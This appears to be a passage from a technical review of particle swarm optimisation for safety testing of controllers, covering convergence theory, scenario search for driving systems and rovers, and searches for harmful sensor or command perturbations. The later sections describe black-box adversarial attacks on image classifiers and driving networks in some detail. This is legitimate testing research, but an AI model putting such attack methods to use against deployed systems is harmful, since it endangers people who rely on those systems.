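The second row matters because many users start with $w = 0.9$ and lower it to 0.4 during the search. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, the swarm is unstable until $w$ falls below about 0.78, which takes 23 of 100 rounds if $w$ falls steadily. Some users accept this so that the swarm explores widely early on. But a swarm that stays unstable is a poor choice, because Cleghorn and Engelbrecht found in earlier experiments that unstable settings almost always did worse than random search.

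Poli's bound applies when $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2020), a later paper with the same main title as the original, showed that the stable region changes in size and shape when they differ. The stagnation assumption also fails while a search is still finding better positions. Cleghorn and Engelbrecht used a weaker assumption, which lets $p$ and $g$ keep changing at random as long as their means and variances eventually settle. All these results describe how particles move, but they do not show that the particles settle where the margin is low. The results come from mathematics and standard test functions, and none involved a learned controller, so a tester should treat the usual settings as a starting point.

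### Neighbourhoods and several swarms

In the worked example, the pull towards the global best, $g$, supplied 83 per cent of the new velocity. When all particles share the same $g$, the swarm gathers around it quickly, which helps the search if $g$ is near a violation and harms it otherwise. One way to slow the gathering is to limit which particles share their best positions.

In a ring, each particle has two neighbours, and the best position found in this group replaces $g$. The program assigns neighbours by their number in the list, not by how close they are in the search space. In a ring of 50, a discovery takes at least 25 rounds to affect the particle on the opposite side, because the update uses only positions that a neighbour has itself visited. Until then, different parts of the ring can search different regions. Poli and colleagues report that a ring converges more slowly than a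 fully connected swarm but gets stuck in local optima less often. A grid in which each particle has four neighbours lies between the two, and did well in a comparison on five test functions.

No arrangement was best on every function, and the ranking also depends on the measure. Rui Mendes, in a 2004 thesis that Poli and colleagues summarise, compared swarms by the lowest score they reached and by how often they met a fixed target, and found no correlation between the two. For falsification, meeting the fixed target, a margin below zero, matters more, so a swarm that reliably reaches −0.1 m is more useful than one that sometimes reaches −10 m and often gets stuck at +2 m.

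Testers can also run several separate swarms. Researchers developed many multi-swarm methods for problems in which the best point moves over time. These methods keep a swarm in each promising region and use an exclusion rule to stop two swarms from occupying the same one. In safety testing, this rule could help find different kinds of failure, such as crashes from high speed at a long distance and crashes from low speed close to the obstacle. The drawback is that each swarm is smaller or runs for fewer rounds. Jing Liang and Ponnuthurai Suganthan used groups of only three particles and reshuffled the groups every five rounds, with good results on functions that have many local optima.

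Whole numbers and categories need a different adaptation. A program can round the number of other cars to the nearest whole number, but changing that variable then affects the margin only when the rounded number changes. The difference $p - x$ has no meaning for categories such as rain, fog and snow. Kennedy and Eberhart's 1997 version for yes/no variables uses the velocity to set the probability that a variable is "yes". In 2007, Poli and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether swarms could compete on more complicated discrete problems, such as finding the best order for a list of events.

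### Premature convergence

A swarm converges prematurely when its particles come together at a point that is not the best one, often around a local optimum. If the early particles find only a broad valley where the margin never drops below 0.5 m, $g$ lies there and pulls the others in, even if there are crashes elsewhere. In Kennedy and Eberhart's first simulations, a strong pull to the global best made the flock rush into local minima, while a strong pull to the personal bests left isolated birds wandering.

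The standard algorithm can also stop at a point where a small change of input would still lower the margin. *A Convergence Proof for the Particle Swarm Optimiser* (van den Bergh and Engelbrecht, 2010) proves that the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. When a particle's position is both its own best and the swarm's best, $p - x$ and $g - x$ are both zero, so only the inertia term still moves it, and that term shrinks every round.

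In the braking car example, suppose that all particles are at position 0.5, which is an initial speed of 15 m/s, and are moving towards higher speeds with a velocity of 0.1. Each step lowers the margin, so each new position is both the personal and the global best. With $w = 0.5$, the steps are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.1. The swarm therefore comes to rest at 0.6, or 17 m/s, where the margin is 15.9 m, even though the margin keeps falling at higher speeds until crashes begin just below 22 m/s.

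Van den Bergh and Engelbrecht give another example, with two particles that differ in only one coordinate. If both start with the same speed and move only along the gap coordinate, every term in the update for speed is zero, so the search never tries a different speed. A large swarm with random starting positions is very unlikely to start this way, and usually some particle is far enough from $g$ to overshoot it. In their experiments, though, swarms of two particles stagnated quickly.

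Their correction changes the update of the best particle only:

$$x' = g + w\,v + s\,(1 - 2r)$$

The last term adds a random step of up to $s$ in either direction in every coordinate, so the best particle never stops completely. The program doubles $s$ after more than five improvements in a row and halves it after more than five failures. Van den Bergh and Engelbrecht prove that the probability of this version reaching a local optimum approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Their proof covers functions whose search space splits into well-behaved regions with one minimum each. It does not guarantee that the swarm finds the global optimum. A tester with access to gradients can also continue from the swarm's best point with a gradient method.

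### Restarts

To be certain of finding a global optimum, the search must keep trying new places forever. Van den Bergh and Engelbrecht describe two ways to do this. The program can periodically move a few particles to random positions, or it can let the swarm converge, record the result and restart the whole swarm.

The second way needs a rule for deciding when the swarm has converged. One rule they tried restarts the swarm when the distance from the global best to the furthest particle falls within a millionth of the size of the search space. In the braking example, that is a difference of 0.02 mm/s in initial speed, far too small to matter. If distances halve every two rounds, shrinking from the full range to a millionth of it takes 40 rounds, while shrinking to a thousandth takes 20. The coarser threshold would therefore save 20 rounds per restart, out of a total of perhaps 100. A single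 distant particle can also delay the restart, so another of their rules requires only that more than 60 per cent of the particles are close to the global best.

They prefer to watch the score itself and restart the search once it stops improving. Their formula divides the improvement by the current best score. This works badly for a safety margin, because as the margin approaches zero, even tiny improvements look large and the program doesn't restart. Restarting when the margin improves by less than a fixed amount, such as 1 cm in ten rounds, avoids the problem.

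The guarantee that comes with restarts has little practical value when there are many variables. Suppose the dangerous inputs fill a tenth of the range of each variable. With two variables, a random particle has a 1 in 100 chance of landing among them. With ten, as in the throttle and brake example, the chance is 1 in $10^{10}$, and that many simulations at two seconds each would take more than 600 years. A swarm does better than random sampling only where the margin guides it towards the dangerous region, so restarts do not help if the margin is flat nearly everywhere.

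### What the convergence theorems cover

Kennedy and Eberhart reported that their swarm found the global optimum of a difficult test function in every run. Van den Bergh and Engelbrecht warn that such claims can make the method look like a proven global optimiser when the evidence is only experimental. Mathematicians have since proved global convergence, but for modified versions of the algorithm.

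Most of these proofs begin by replacing the global best with a weighted average of positions:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{-\alpha f(x_i)}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha f(x_i)}}$$

The ordinary global best is hard to analyse because it jumps from one particle to another when their ranking changes, whereas the weighted average moves smoothly. For a large $\alpha$ the two are almost the same. In the braking example, three particles at 11, 20 and 21 m/s have margins of 29.9, 6.7 and 3.25 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per metre, their weighted average is 20.97 m/s, very close to the best particle's 21 m/s. The proofs then replace the finite swarm with an infinitely large one, so that one probability distribution describes all the particles.

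Huang, Qiu and Riedl (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization Methods*, apply this approach to a swarm that moves in continuous time and keeps a smoothed version of the personal bests. They show that the distribution contracts to a single point, and that for a large enough $\alpha$ the score at this point is close to the global minimum. The result requires suitable parameters, a suitable starting distribution and a condition on the shape of the score function. For a version without personal bests, they bound the error from using a finite number of particles.

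In *Long-time Stability and Convergence of Particle Swarm Optimization*, Borghi, Huang and Kim (2026) analyse a version that moves in separate rounds, as real programs do. They drop the personal bests and add a small amount of noise that never dies out, which keeps the swarm from freezing too early. Under their conditions, the swarm's average position ends up near a global minimiser. Over a fixed number of rounds, the error from using $N$ particles instead of infinitely many shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so using four times as many particles halves it.

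These results do not carry over to the standard algorithm. Hoffmann, Kim and Teegavarapu (2026), in *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Particle Swarm Optimization*, examine one obstacle, the link between randomness and pull in the standard formula. A random number between 0 and $c$ has an average of $c/2$ and a standard deviation of $c/(2\sqrt{3})$, so the noise is about 58 per cent as strong as the average pull, whatever $c$ is. Consensus-based optimisation, a simpler relative of the particle swarm, lets the user set pull and noise separately, and its convergence proofs rely on that freedom. Hoffmann and colleagues show that some parameters satisfy the conditions of these proofs even with the link in place, but the range of such parameters shrinks as the smoothed model approaches the standard algorithm. They conclude that the version in most software toolboxes still has almost no theoretical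 guarantees.

The proofs that Hoffmann and colleagues study also assume that the score has bounded second derivatives, which the safety margin lacks because it has corners. Huang and colleagues allow corners but not jumps, which a gear change can cause.

However, a tester needs less than these theorems guarantee, because any input with a negative margin is enough, not only the worst one. A tester would most like to know the chance of finding an existing violation within a few thousand simulations, which none of the theorems gives. For a particular controller, the tester has to estimate that chance by running the search many times, ideally on a version with a known fault.

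### Counting simulations

A swarm of 50 particles that runs for 100 rounds, counting the random starting positions as the first round, needs at most 5,000 simulations. It needs fewer if it finds a violation, because the search then stops early. If each simulation takes two seconds, all 5,000 take about 2.8 hours when run one after another on one machine. The swarm's own arithmetic takes a negligible part of that time.

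The simulations within a round do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. With 50 machines, a round takes two seconds and the whole search takes 200 seconds. With 20 machines, each round needs three batches and the search takes ten minutes. More than 50 machines would not speed up the search, because each round needs the results of the one before. If some simulations take longer than others, machines that finish early have to wait, unless the program updates each particle as soon as its own result arrives.

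The same 5,000 simulations could also be split into 250 rounds of 20 particles or 20 rounds of 250 particles. Poli and colleagues say that swarms commonly have 20 to 50 particles, and mention some evidence that problems with more variables need larger swarms. With enough machines, the 250-particle swarm finishes first, in 40 seconds, but its particles have only 19 updates to use what the swarm has found. Smaller budgets make the choice harder. With 1,500 simulations, for example, 50 particles get only 30 rounds.

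One search is rarely enough to judge the method, because different random numbers may give a different result. Thirty searches of 5,000 simulations each take up to 83 hours on one machine.

Randomness in the simulator makes the search take longer. If the simulation includes sensor noise, the same input can score 2 m in one run and 5 m in the next. The standard algorithm never re-scores a stored best, so one unusually low margin can attract the swarm for the rest of the search. Poli and colleagues describe a version that combines several evaluations of the same input. It did considerably better than the standard algorithm on noisy problems, including one in which robots learned to avoid obstacles. With five simulations per input, the search of 50 particles and 100 rounds would need 25,000 simulations, or almost 14 hours on one machine.

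## Finding dangerous starting states and traffic situations

The most direct way to test a controller with a particle swarm is to make each particle a starting state. *Model Checking Cyber-Physical Systems using Particle Swarm Optimization* (Phan, Smolka and colleagues, 2017) does this for the Quickbot, a small wheeled rover that has to reach a target without hitting anything. The controller tested was the default one in Sim.I.am, a Matlab simulator for mobile robots. Model checking normally covers every state a system can reach, but a swarm visits only some of them, so the method is falsification.

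### The Quickbot rover

The search had six variables: the rover's starting position $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$, its rate of turn $\omega$, and the position of the target $(x_T, y_T)$. Forward speed was not among them, because this controller keeps it constant and only steers. To score a starting state $s$, the program ran the controller for one time step and took the rover's new position $(x', y')$:

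$$J(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the rover collides at } (x', y') \\ \text{distance from } (x', y') \text{ to the nearest obstacle} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This score cannot rank one collision above another, but the search stopped at the first one anyway.

Phan and colleagues minimised $J$ with Matlab's `particleswarm` function. Each run took three to four minutes on a laptop, and each found a different counterexample. From the four they show, they inferred that the rover may tend to collide when it turns at the corner of an obstacle. They left investigating the cause for later work.

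The one-step look-ahead weakens this result. Over one short step, the rover's new position depends almost entirely on its starting position, heading and speed. The steering command changes the rate of turn, which has little time to affect the position. A rover that starts a few millimetres from a wall and faces it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Phan and colleagues did not check whether the controller would ever bring the rover into the states they found, or whether a different command would have prevented the collision. Still, if only geometry mattered, collisions would be expected along straight walls too, so the controller plausibly handles corners badly. Starting the rover further back and running the controller for longer would show whether it does.

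The study's results also do not apply directly to learned controllers, because engineers had written the controller by hand. The map of obstacles was fixed, although Phan and colleagues planned to add obstacle positions to the search. They did not compare the swarm with random sampling, which might have found collisions just as quickly with six variables. Their plot of the visited states shows the particles gathering at a collision, but does not show that they reached it faster than another method would have. They chose a swarm because it does not require $J$ to have a derivative, and note that other optimisers could replace it.

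### From one step to a whole run

The swarm algorithm stays the same when the controller is a neural network, but the run has to change. If the rover starts well clear of every obstacle, drives for hundreds of steps and then crashes, the controller has steered it into the crash. The score is the safety margin of the whole run.

Longer runs take longer to evaluate. A ten-second run at 20 steps a second has 200 steps, so each evaluation takes about 200 times as long as a single step. If simulation took up most of the three to four minutes of the Quickbot search, the same search over 200 steps would take 10 to 13 hours.

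The score also becomes less regular. A car may pass an obstacle on the left from one starting position and on the right from another a few centimetres away, and the margin can jump between the two. Neural networks that interpret camera images add further irregularities. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Mori and colleagues tested a system with such a network on a grid of settings and estimated the results in between. A finer grid improved the estimates only up to a point, because the results contained outliers and fluctuations. Mori and colleagues suggested that random sampling or optimisation might catch what a grid misses. A swarm can land on an outlier, but only by luck if the margins around it look normal.

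On the other hand, a longer run gives the system time to recover from an error. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, gives the example of a camera system that misses the car in front for one frame because of glare. Software that tracks objects across frames will very likely correct this. As with the braking car, such an error leads to an accident only when the gap is too small, so a search needs variables for both the trigger (the glare) and the situation (the gap). The usual distance score helps only with the situation, because it does not measure how close the network came to missing the car.

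If a controller's network uses the last few seconds of sensor data, its memory is also part of the starting state. When a simulation begins in the middle of an emergency, that memory is either empty or filled with invented data. The tester can avoid this by simulating a few seconds of ordinary driving first, which makes each run longer.

### Traffic as the search space

For a car, the starting state includes the other vehicles. Klischat and Althoff (2019), in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, searched for difficult traffic with a particle swarm and with differential evolution, another population method, which builds new trials from the differences between old ones. They began with harmless situations and changed three numbers for each surrounding vehicle: its position along the lane, its initial speed (by up to 3 m/s) and its acceleration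 (by up to 5 m/s²). If $\hat{s}(t)$ is the vehicle's original position along the lane at time $t$, the new one is

$$s(t) = \hat{s}(t) + \Delta s + \Delta v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,t^2$$

The score is based on the drivable area, the part of the road that the tested car can reach within the next three seconds without crashing. The goal of the search is to shrink this area to a chosen fraction of its size on an empty road.

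| | Intersection | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding vehicles | 3 | 13 |
| Search variables | 9 | 39 |
| Particles | 90 | 195 |
| Rounds | 45 | 45 |
| Computing time | 22 minutes | 202 minutes |

A vehicle that never comes near the drivable area has no effect on the score, so the search space has large flat regions. The program therefore stopped every few rounds to exclude starting positions from which a vehicle could not interfere. It also moved vehicles apart if they would have collided with each other.

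At the intersection, particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution did about equally well for 12 rounds. Differential evolution then almost stopped improving, while the swarm reached a much better score. The swarm also did better on the motorway, where differential evolution converged too early. But this is one comparison in each of two situations, with no repeated runs reported, so it may be weak evidence about other problems. In the swarm's final intersection scenario, a car comes from the left and ignores the tested car's right of way, so the tested car has to brake hard or swerve to the right.

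This search runs without a controller. Some drivable area always remains, so the search does not drift towards situations that no controller could survive. Testers can also use the same situations for several controllers. However, a particular controller may handle all of these difficult situations well and still have weaknesses unrelated to how much room it has, such as misreading a camera image. To find such weaknesses, the tester has to run the controller during the search.

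### Swarm tests of learned drivers

Very few published studies use a particle swarm to find dangerous starting states or traffic situations for a learned driving policy. The clearest recent example is *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five driving systems. These included InterFuser and TF++, two neural networks trained to drive from sensor data, which both ran in Carla, a detailed driving simulator. The tests covered six situations that cause high economic losses in the United States, such as a car in front that brakes suddenly, a car that cuts in, and a car that crosses at a junction without traffic lights.

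Their score combines danger and naturalness. The danger $A$ rises with the number of collisions and falls with the shortest time to collision during the run. The naturalness $N$ comes from a model trained on recorded traffic, which estimates how likely a scenario is. With both rescaled to between 0 and 1, the swarm maximises

$$G = \bigl(A^{\omega^2} + N^{(1-\omega)^2}\bigr)^{e^{\omega(1-\omega)}}$$

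The tester chooses the weight $\omega$. The search looks only for danger at $\omega = 1$ and only for ordinary traffic at $\omega = 0$. The outer exponent does not affect the swarm, because it is the same for every particle in a search and does not change their ranking.

Yan and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each driving system and situation, and repeated this ten times. They did the same with BehAVExplor, an earlier tool that looks for varied behaviour. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that ended in an accident, averaged over the six situations:

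| Driving system | BehAVExplor | Swarm, $\omega = 0$ | Swarm, $\omega = 0.5$ | Swarm, $\omega = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 17.4 | 11.7 | 43.6 | 56.0 |
| TF++ | 15.7 | 6.8 | 34.2 | 50.4 |

The most aggressive search produced about 560 accidents per 1,000 scenarios for InterFuser, but many of these reveal little about how well it drives. Yan and colleagues describe a high-risk scenario in which a car swerves out of the blind spot straight into the tested car. They consider such a result useless because no driver could react in time. They learned more from a medium-risk scenario in which another car edged slightly over the lane line and almost stopped. InterFuser drove into it, although moving a little to the right would have avoided the collision.

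Accident rates also differed greatly between situations, which the averages do not show. When a car cut in from the left, InterFuser's accident rate was 6.8 per cent at $\omega = 0$ and 67 per cent at $\omega = 1$. When the car in front braked, the rate was already 40 per cent at $\omega = 0$, where the search did not try to cause a crash, so a tester could probably find that weakness without a swarm.

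The study shows that a swarm can find many crashes of learned drivers, but not how much the swarm method contributed to that result. Yan and colleagues did not run random sampling or a standard swarm with the same score, so the advantage over BehAVExplor may come mostly from the score. They also do not give the number of particles or list the variables for each situation, which makes the search hard to compare with others.

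Other recent tests of learned drivers use different methods. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, a language model generates a vehicle that threatens the tested car, and the method then adjusts the surrounding traffic to make the threat worse. It found 32 per cent more severe collisions on average than the best earlier methods in tests on driving models trained by reinforcement learning.

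There seems to be no published swarm test of a learned flight policy for drones. The overall winner of two drone-testing competitions in 2025, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), also did not use a swarm. It generates tests pseudo-randomly, tries them in a simplified simulator that runs about ten times as fast as the full one, and repeats the tests with predicted violations in the full simulator. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) replaces most of the simulation with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle, and reuses this network for other flight missions with equivalent geometry. The network is a surrogate model, an approximation of the tested system that takes less computation, and does not fly the drone. Reusing it is risky because a drone may behave differently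 in two layouts that are geometrically equivalent. A swarm could use both the simplified simulator and the surrogate model, provided that the tester confirms every failure in the full simulator.

### Why one worst case is not enough

Hauer and Holzmüller (2018), in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*, give a reasonable argument for looking only for the worst case. They propose sorting driving situations into types, such as lane changes, and searching each type for the scenario in which the system behaves worst. If the system stays within safe limits there, they assume it is safe in every other scenario of that type. They suggest particle swarms and genetic algorithms for the search.

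The argument depends on finding the true worst case, which no swarm can guarantee. Hauer and Holzmüller accept that testing cannot prove the absence of faults. Their argument also covers only systems that pass. If a system fails, developers learn nothing about its other failures from the worst one. They can repair the system, but each repair requires a new search and, for a learned controller, usually more training. A list of different failures is more useful to them. It also helps with later versions, since Hauer and Holzmüller warn that a scenario that exposes a fault in one system may be useless for a slightly different one.

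Running the search many times may not produce such a list. *DiCriTest: Testing Scenario Generation for Decision-Making Agents* points out that existing methods often generate very similar scenarios. Each Quickbot search found a different counterexample, but they may all have had the same cause.

One remedy is to divide the swarm into groups. Zengin, Derebaşı and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scenario Reduction of ALKS Development by Using Searching Methods*, where they tested an automated lane-keeping system that they do not describe as learned. The car follows another vehicle that brakes, and the search varies the initial speed (0 to 130 km/h), the braking of the vehicle in front (0 to 10 m/s²) and the initial gap (0 to 10 seconds). The score combines four measures, including the smallest distance and the hardest braking. In every round, k-means clustering divides the particles into five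 groups by position, and each group moves towards its own most dangerous scenarios.

With 300 particles and 20 rounds, or 6,000 simulations, 228 particles ended in the most critical fifth of the scale. Zengin and colleagues compare this 76 per cent with 23 per cent for combinatorial testing, which covers all pairs of parameter values without using the results. The comparison is unfair because combinatorial testing used only 286 simulations and they judged its scenarios by distance alone. Since the initial gap can be close to zero, some of the swarm's scenarios may also be impossible for any controller to handle safely. The 228 particles form only five groups, so they represent fewer than 228 different failures, perhaps fewer than five.

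### Species of failures

The swarm of Yan and colleagues lets the number of groups vary. It divides the particles into species, and the best position in a particle's own species replaces the global best in the velocity formula. Two particles belong to different species if they differ in at least one variable by more than a threshold. For a variable that runs from $a_i$ to $b_i$, the threshold is

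$$\tau_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{M^{1/D}}$$

where $D$ is the number of variables and $M$ a constant that the tester chooses.

In the earlier braking-car example, let speeds range from 5 to 25 m/s and gaps from 0 to 100 m, with $M = 25$ and thresholds of 4 m/s and 20 m. A controller that always brakes at 6 m/s² crashes from 24 m/s at 45 m, from 22 m/s at 38 m, and from 12 m/s at 10 m, although full braking would have prevented all three. The first two starts belong to the same species and the third to another, so a swarm can keep the third even if the other crashes are much worse.

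The constant $M$ is roughly the number of boxes into which the thresholds divide the search space. With two variables, $M = 25$ gives five divisions per variable. With ten variables and the same $M$, each threshold is 72 per cent of the variable's range, so very different inputs end up in the same species. Keeping five divisions per variable would take almost ten million boxes, far more than the number of particles in any swarm.

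Changing the score can also increase the variety of crashes found. Yan and colleagues sorted crashes of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, into 18 types by direction of impact and difference in speed. Searches with five values of $\omega$ found 17 of these types in total, but no single value found more than 15. Some types appeared only when the search gave more weight to ordinary traffic.

Different inputs can lead to the same failure, so Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, compare the crashes rather than the inputs. They use a genetic algorithm with species, not a particle swarm, but their method of grouping crashes does not depend on how the search creates new trials.

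In the simulations, two cars approach an intersection or a roundabout on fixed paths. The search varies when each car enters (0 to 10 seconds) and how fast the other car drives (0 to 30 m/s). The tested car always drives at 5 m/s. A collision scores half the relative speed at impact, and any other run scores the negative of the smallest distance between the cars, so higher scores are more dangerous.

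To compare two scenarios, they look at the moment when the cars are closest. One angle, $\theta$, is the difference between the cars' headings, and another, $\phi$, is the direction in which the other car lies as seen from the tested car. The first separates head-on from rear-end collisions, and the second shows which side of the car is hit. The dissimilarity of two scenarios is

$$d = \sqrt{0.5\,\Delta\theta^2 + 0.5\,\Delta\phi^2}$$

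where $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\phi$ are the differences between the scenarios' angles in radians.

In each generation, the program goes through the scenarios from worst to least bad, and the worst becomes the seed of the first species. Every later scenario whose dissimilarity to all existing seeds exceeds 0.3 starts a new species, so two crashes with the same $\phi$ count as different if their values of $\theta$ differ by more than about 24 degrees. The program then recombines and mutates scenarios within each species. It carries the seeds over into the next generation, so a rare kind of crash survives even if other kinds score worse.

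Javanmardi and colleagues compared this with a version that forms species by differences in the three inputs. Both used 500 scenarios and 60 generations, about 30,000 evaluations per run, and they ran each version ten times. They describe one run in detail:

| | Species by angle of crash | Species by input |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 4 seeds, all different | 6 seeds, 2 kinds |
| Roundabout | 3 seeds, all different | 9 seeds, 2 kinds |

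Grouping by input missed all the rear-end collisions at the intersection. Many of the duplicates come from the choice of inputs. Both cars follow fixed paths at constant speeds, so if both enter four seconds later, the same crash happens four seconds later, even though the two sets of inputs are far apart.

The new grouping also gave a higher average dissimilarity between seeds over the ten runs. This is to be expected, because it uses the same dissimilarity measure to form its species. The missing rear-end collisions are more convincing evidence. But the simulated car never brakes or steers to avoid anything, so the experiment tests the search method, not a controller. With a real controller, some of these crashes would disappear and different ones might occur.

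A particle swarm could form its species in the same way without extra simulations, because every run already contains the moment of closest approach, even if it ends safely. But two particles with similar crashes can have very different inputs, and pulling one towards the other may lead it through a region where the controller drives safely. Pulling each particle only towards nearby members of its species would reduce this problem. The angles also describe only how a crash looks. Two rear-end collisions may have different causes, for example if the network failed to detect the car in front in one and braked too late in the other. A tester who wants to separate them also has to compare what the controller perceived and which commands it gave.

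## Finding harmful changes to sensor readings and motor commands

A controller that copes with every starting state and every traffic situation may still fail when a sensor reads slightly wrong or a motor responds slightly too strongly. To find such failures, a tester keeps the situation fixed and searches over small changes to what the controller reads or commands. If $y_t$ is the measurement at step $t$ and $\pi$ the controller, the plant receives the command

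$$\tilde u_t = \pi(y_t + \delta_t) + \eta_t, \qquad |\delta_{t,i}| \le \epsilon_i, \quad |\eta_{t,j}| \le \kappa_j$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change to the readings and $\eta_t$ the change to the command. The search looks for changes within the limits $\epsilon_i$ and $\kappa_j$ that make the safety margin of the run as low as possible. Each number needs its own limit because the units differ. A change of 0.1 may mean 10 cm in a position but almost 6 degrees in a tilt angle.

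Errors in readings and errors in commands have different effects. Suppose the braking car's controller is designed to stop the car 2 m short of the obstacle, and its gap sensor always reads 3 m too much. The controller cannot detect the error, so the car hits the obstacle. If the brakes instead deliver 6 per cent less braking than the controller commands, the gap shrinks faster than it should. A controller that reacts to the measured gap then commands harder braking, and the car may still stop in time.

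### How many numbers the search has to choose

The size of the search depends on how the change may vary during a run. It can stay the same throughout, as with a badly calibrated sensor. A planned sequence has a different value at every step, all chosen before the run starts. The program can also compute each change during the run, from the reading that has just arrived. For a run of 100 steps, or five seconds of braking, the search has to choose this many numbers:

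| Change | Sensor with 10 numbers | Image with 7,056 pixels | One evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same throughout | 10 | 7,056 | one simulation |
| Planned sequence | 1,000 | 705,600 | one simulation |
| Computed at each step | 10, in each of 100 searches | 7,056, in each of 100 searches | usually one query of the controller |

A standard swarm can easily search over ten numbers, one for each sensor reading. Using six control points per reading reduces the planned sequence for the sensor from 1,000 numbers to 60. The sequence for the image still has more than 42,000 numbers, even though the image is only 84 by 84 pixels and greyscale, because each pixel needs its own six control points.

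A planned sequence of disturbances can exploit timing, for example by pushing a walking robot sideways just as its weight comes down on one foot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used such sequences against learned controllers for four-legged robots. Even controllers among the most robust failed under well-chosen sequences of small disturbances.

A search at each step has to score a change before the run ends, so it needs a substitute for the safety margin. The substitute can be how far the change shifts the command from the original, or how close it brings the command to one the tester considers bad. A swarm of 20 particles with 10 rounds per step makes 20,000 queries to the controller in a run of 100 steps, but none of them requires a simulation. However, a large change in the command may do no harm, for example when the braking car is still far from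 the obstacle.

The tester can also use a rule to compute the change from the readings, such as a linear function. For ten readings, a linear rule has 110 coefficients. A swarm can search over these coefficients and score each rule by the margin of a complete run. The changes then react to events during the run without a new search at every step.

### A particle swarm for images

Researchers who attack image classifiers have already adapted particle swarms to thousands of dimensions. The best-known example is AdversarialPSO, which Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, designed for attackers who can only submit images and read the classifier's confidence in each label. Each particle is an altered copy of the same image. The swarm maximises

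$$F(x') = |p_0 - p_1| - \frac{c}{n}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $p_0$ and $p_1$ the classifier's confidence in the original label before and after the change, $n$ the number of values in the image, and $c$ a weight. The second term penalises large changes.

Several modifications help the swarm search so many dimensions. Each particle starts with changes to a random subset of values, 5 per cent of them for small colour photographs. The velocity formula determines only whether a value goes up or down, and a separate step size determines how far. The program also keeps every value within a fixed distance of the original. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, a final stage undoes as much of the change as it can while keeping the label wrong.

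Mosli and colleagues also tried a variant called SWISS, in which each particle changes one continuous stretch of the image by a large amount. The program keeps the stretches that change the label, divides them among the particles and repeats the process on smaller pieces. This shows which parts of the image matter to the classifier, but usually takes more queries than AdversarialPSO. On the colour photographs, SWISS needed 2,457 queries on average and AdversarialPSO 1,224, with almost the same success rate.

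The table compares AdversarialPSO with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time. In both cases, any wrong label counts as a success.

| Images | Values per image | AdversarialPSO: success | Queries | ZOO: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 96.3% | 593 | 100% | 384,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 99.6% | 1,224 | 100% | 128,000 |
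| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 268,203 | 82.0% | 2,833 | 88.9% | 1,280,000 |

AdversarialPSO used far fewer queries than ZOO, but the comparison overstates its advantage. ZOO's changes were roughly three to seven times smaller, and Mosli and colleagues calculated ZOO's query counts from its published settings. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, AdversarialPSO succeeded for only about 72 per cent of the digits and small photographs, while ZOO succeeded for at least 96 per cent.

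The success rates also weren't measured under a fixed limit on the change, because the program doubled both the step size and the limit whenever the swarm made no progress for five rounds. A safety tester can't do that, because the limit represents the errors that the controller should be able to handle. Tests on 100 small photographs with a fixed limit are more informative. With a limit of 0.15, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a swarm of 10 particles succeeded on 63 per cent of the images with an average of 215 queries. A swarm of 100 succeeded on 96 per cent with an average of 1,618. Halving the limit to 0.075 reduced the larger swarm's success rate to 83 per cent and raised its average to 2,764 queries.

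Particle swarms have not become a standard tool for such attacks. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* tried one on image classifiers but got better results by estimating gradients. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists representative evolutionary attacks on prediction models, language models and other systems, including genetic algorithms, differential evolution and relatives of CMA-ES, but no particle swarms.

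### From a single image to a whole run

AdversarialPSO needs about a thousand queries to attack a classifier on one small photograph. A controller receives a new image at every step, so searching each image separately would take over 120,000 queries for a run of 100 steps. The program also can't prepare the changes in advance from a recorded run, because every altered command changes the images that follow.

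The score does not carry over either. A classifier's confidence usually falls a little with each helpful change, long before the label becomes wrong, but the safety margin may stay flat until a change is large enough to affect the plant's path. The final stage that shrinks the change is still useful because it can show how small an error can cause a crash, but each attempt to shrink the change requires a simulation.

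A single change can nevertheless work for many images in a row. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a network that drives a simulated racing car from camera images. They didn't use a swarm. Their method estimated gradients from queries, with two queries per pixel, or 14,112 per image. The table gives the car's total reward over 500 frames when no pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

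| Change to the images | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 571 |
| Random, the same in all frames | 582 |
| Computed separately for each frame | 12 |
| Computed from the first 10 frames, then reused | 9 |

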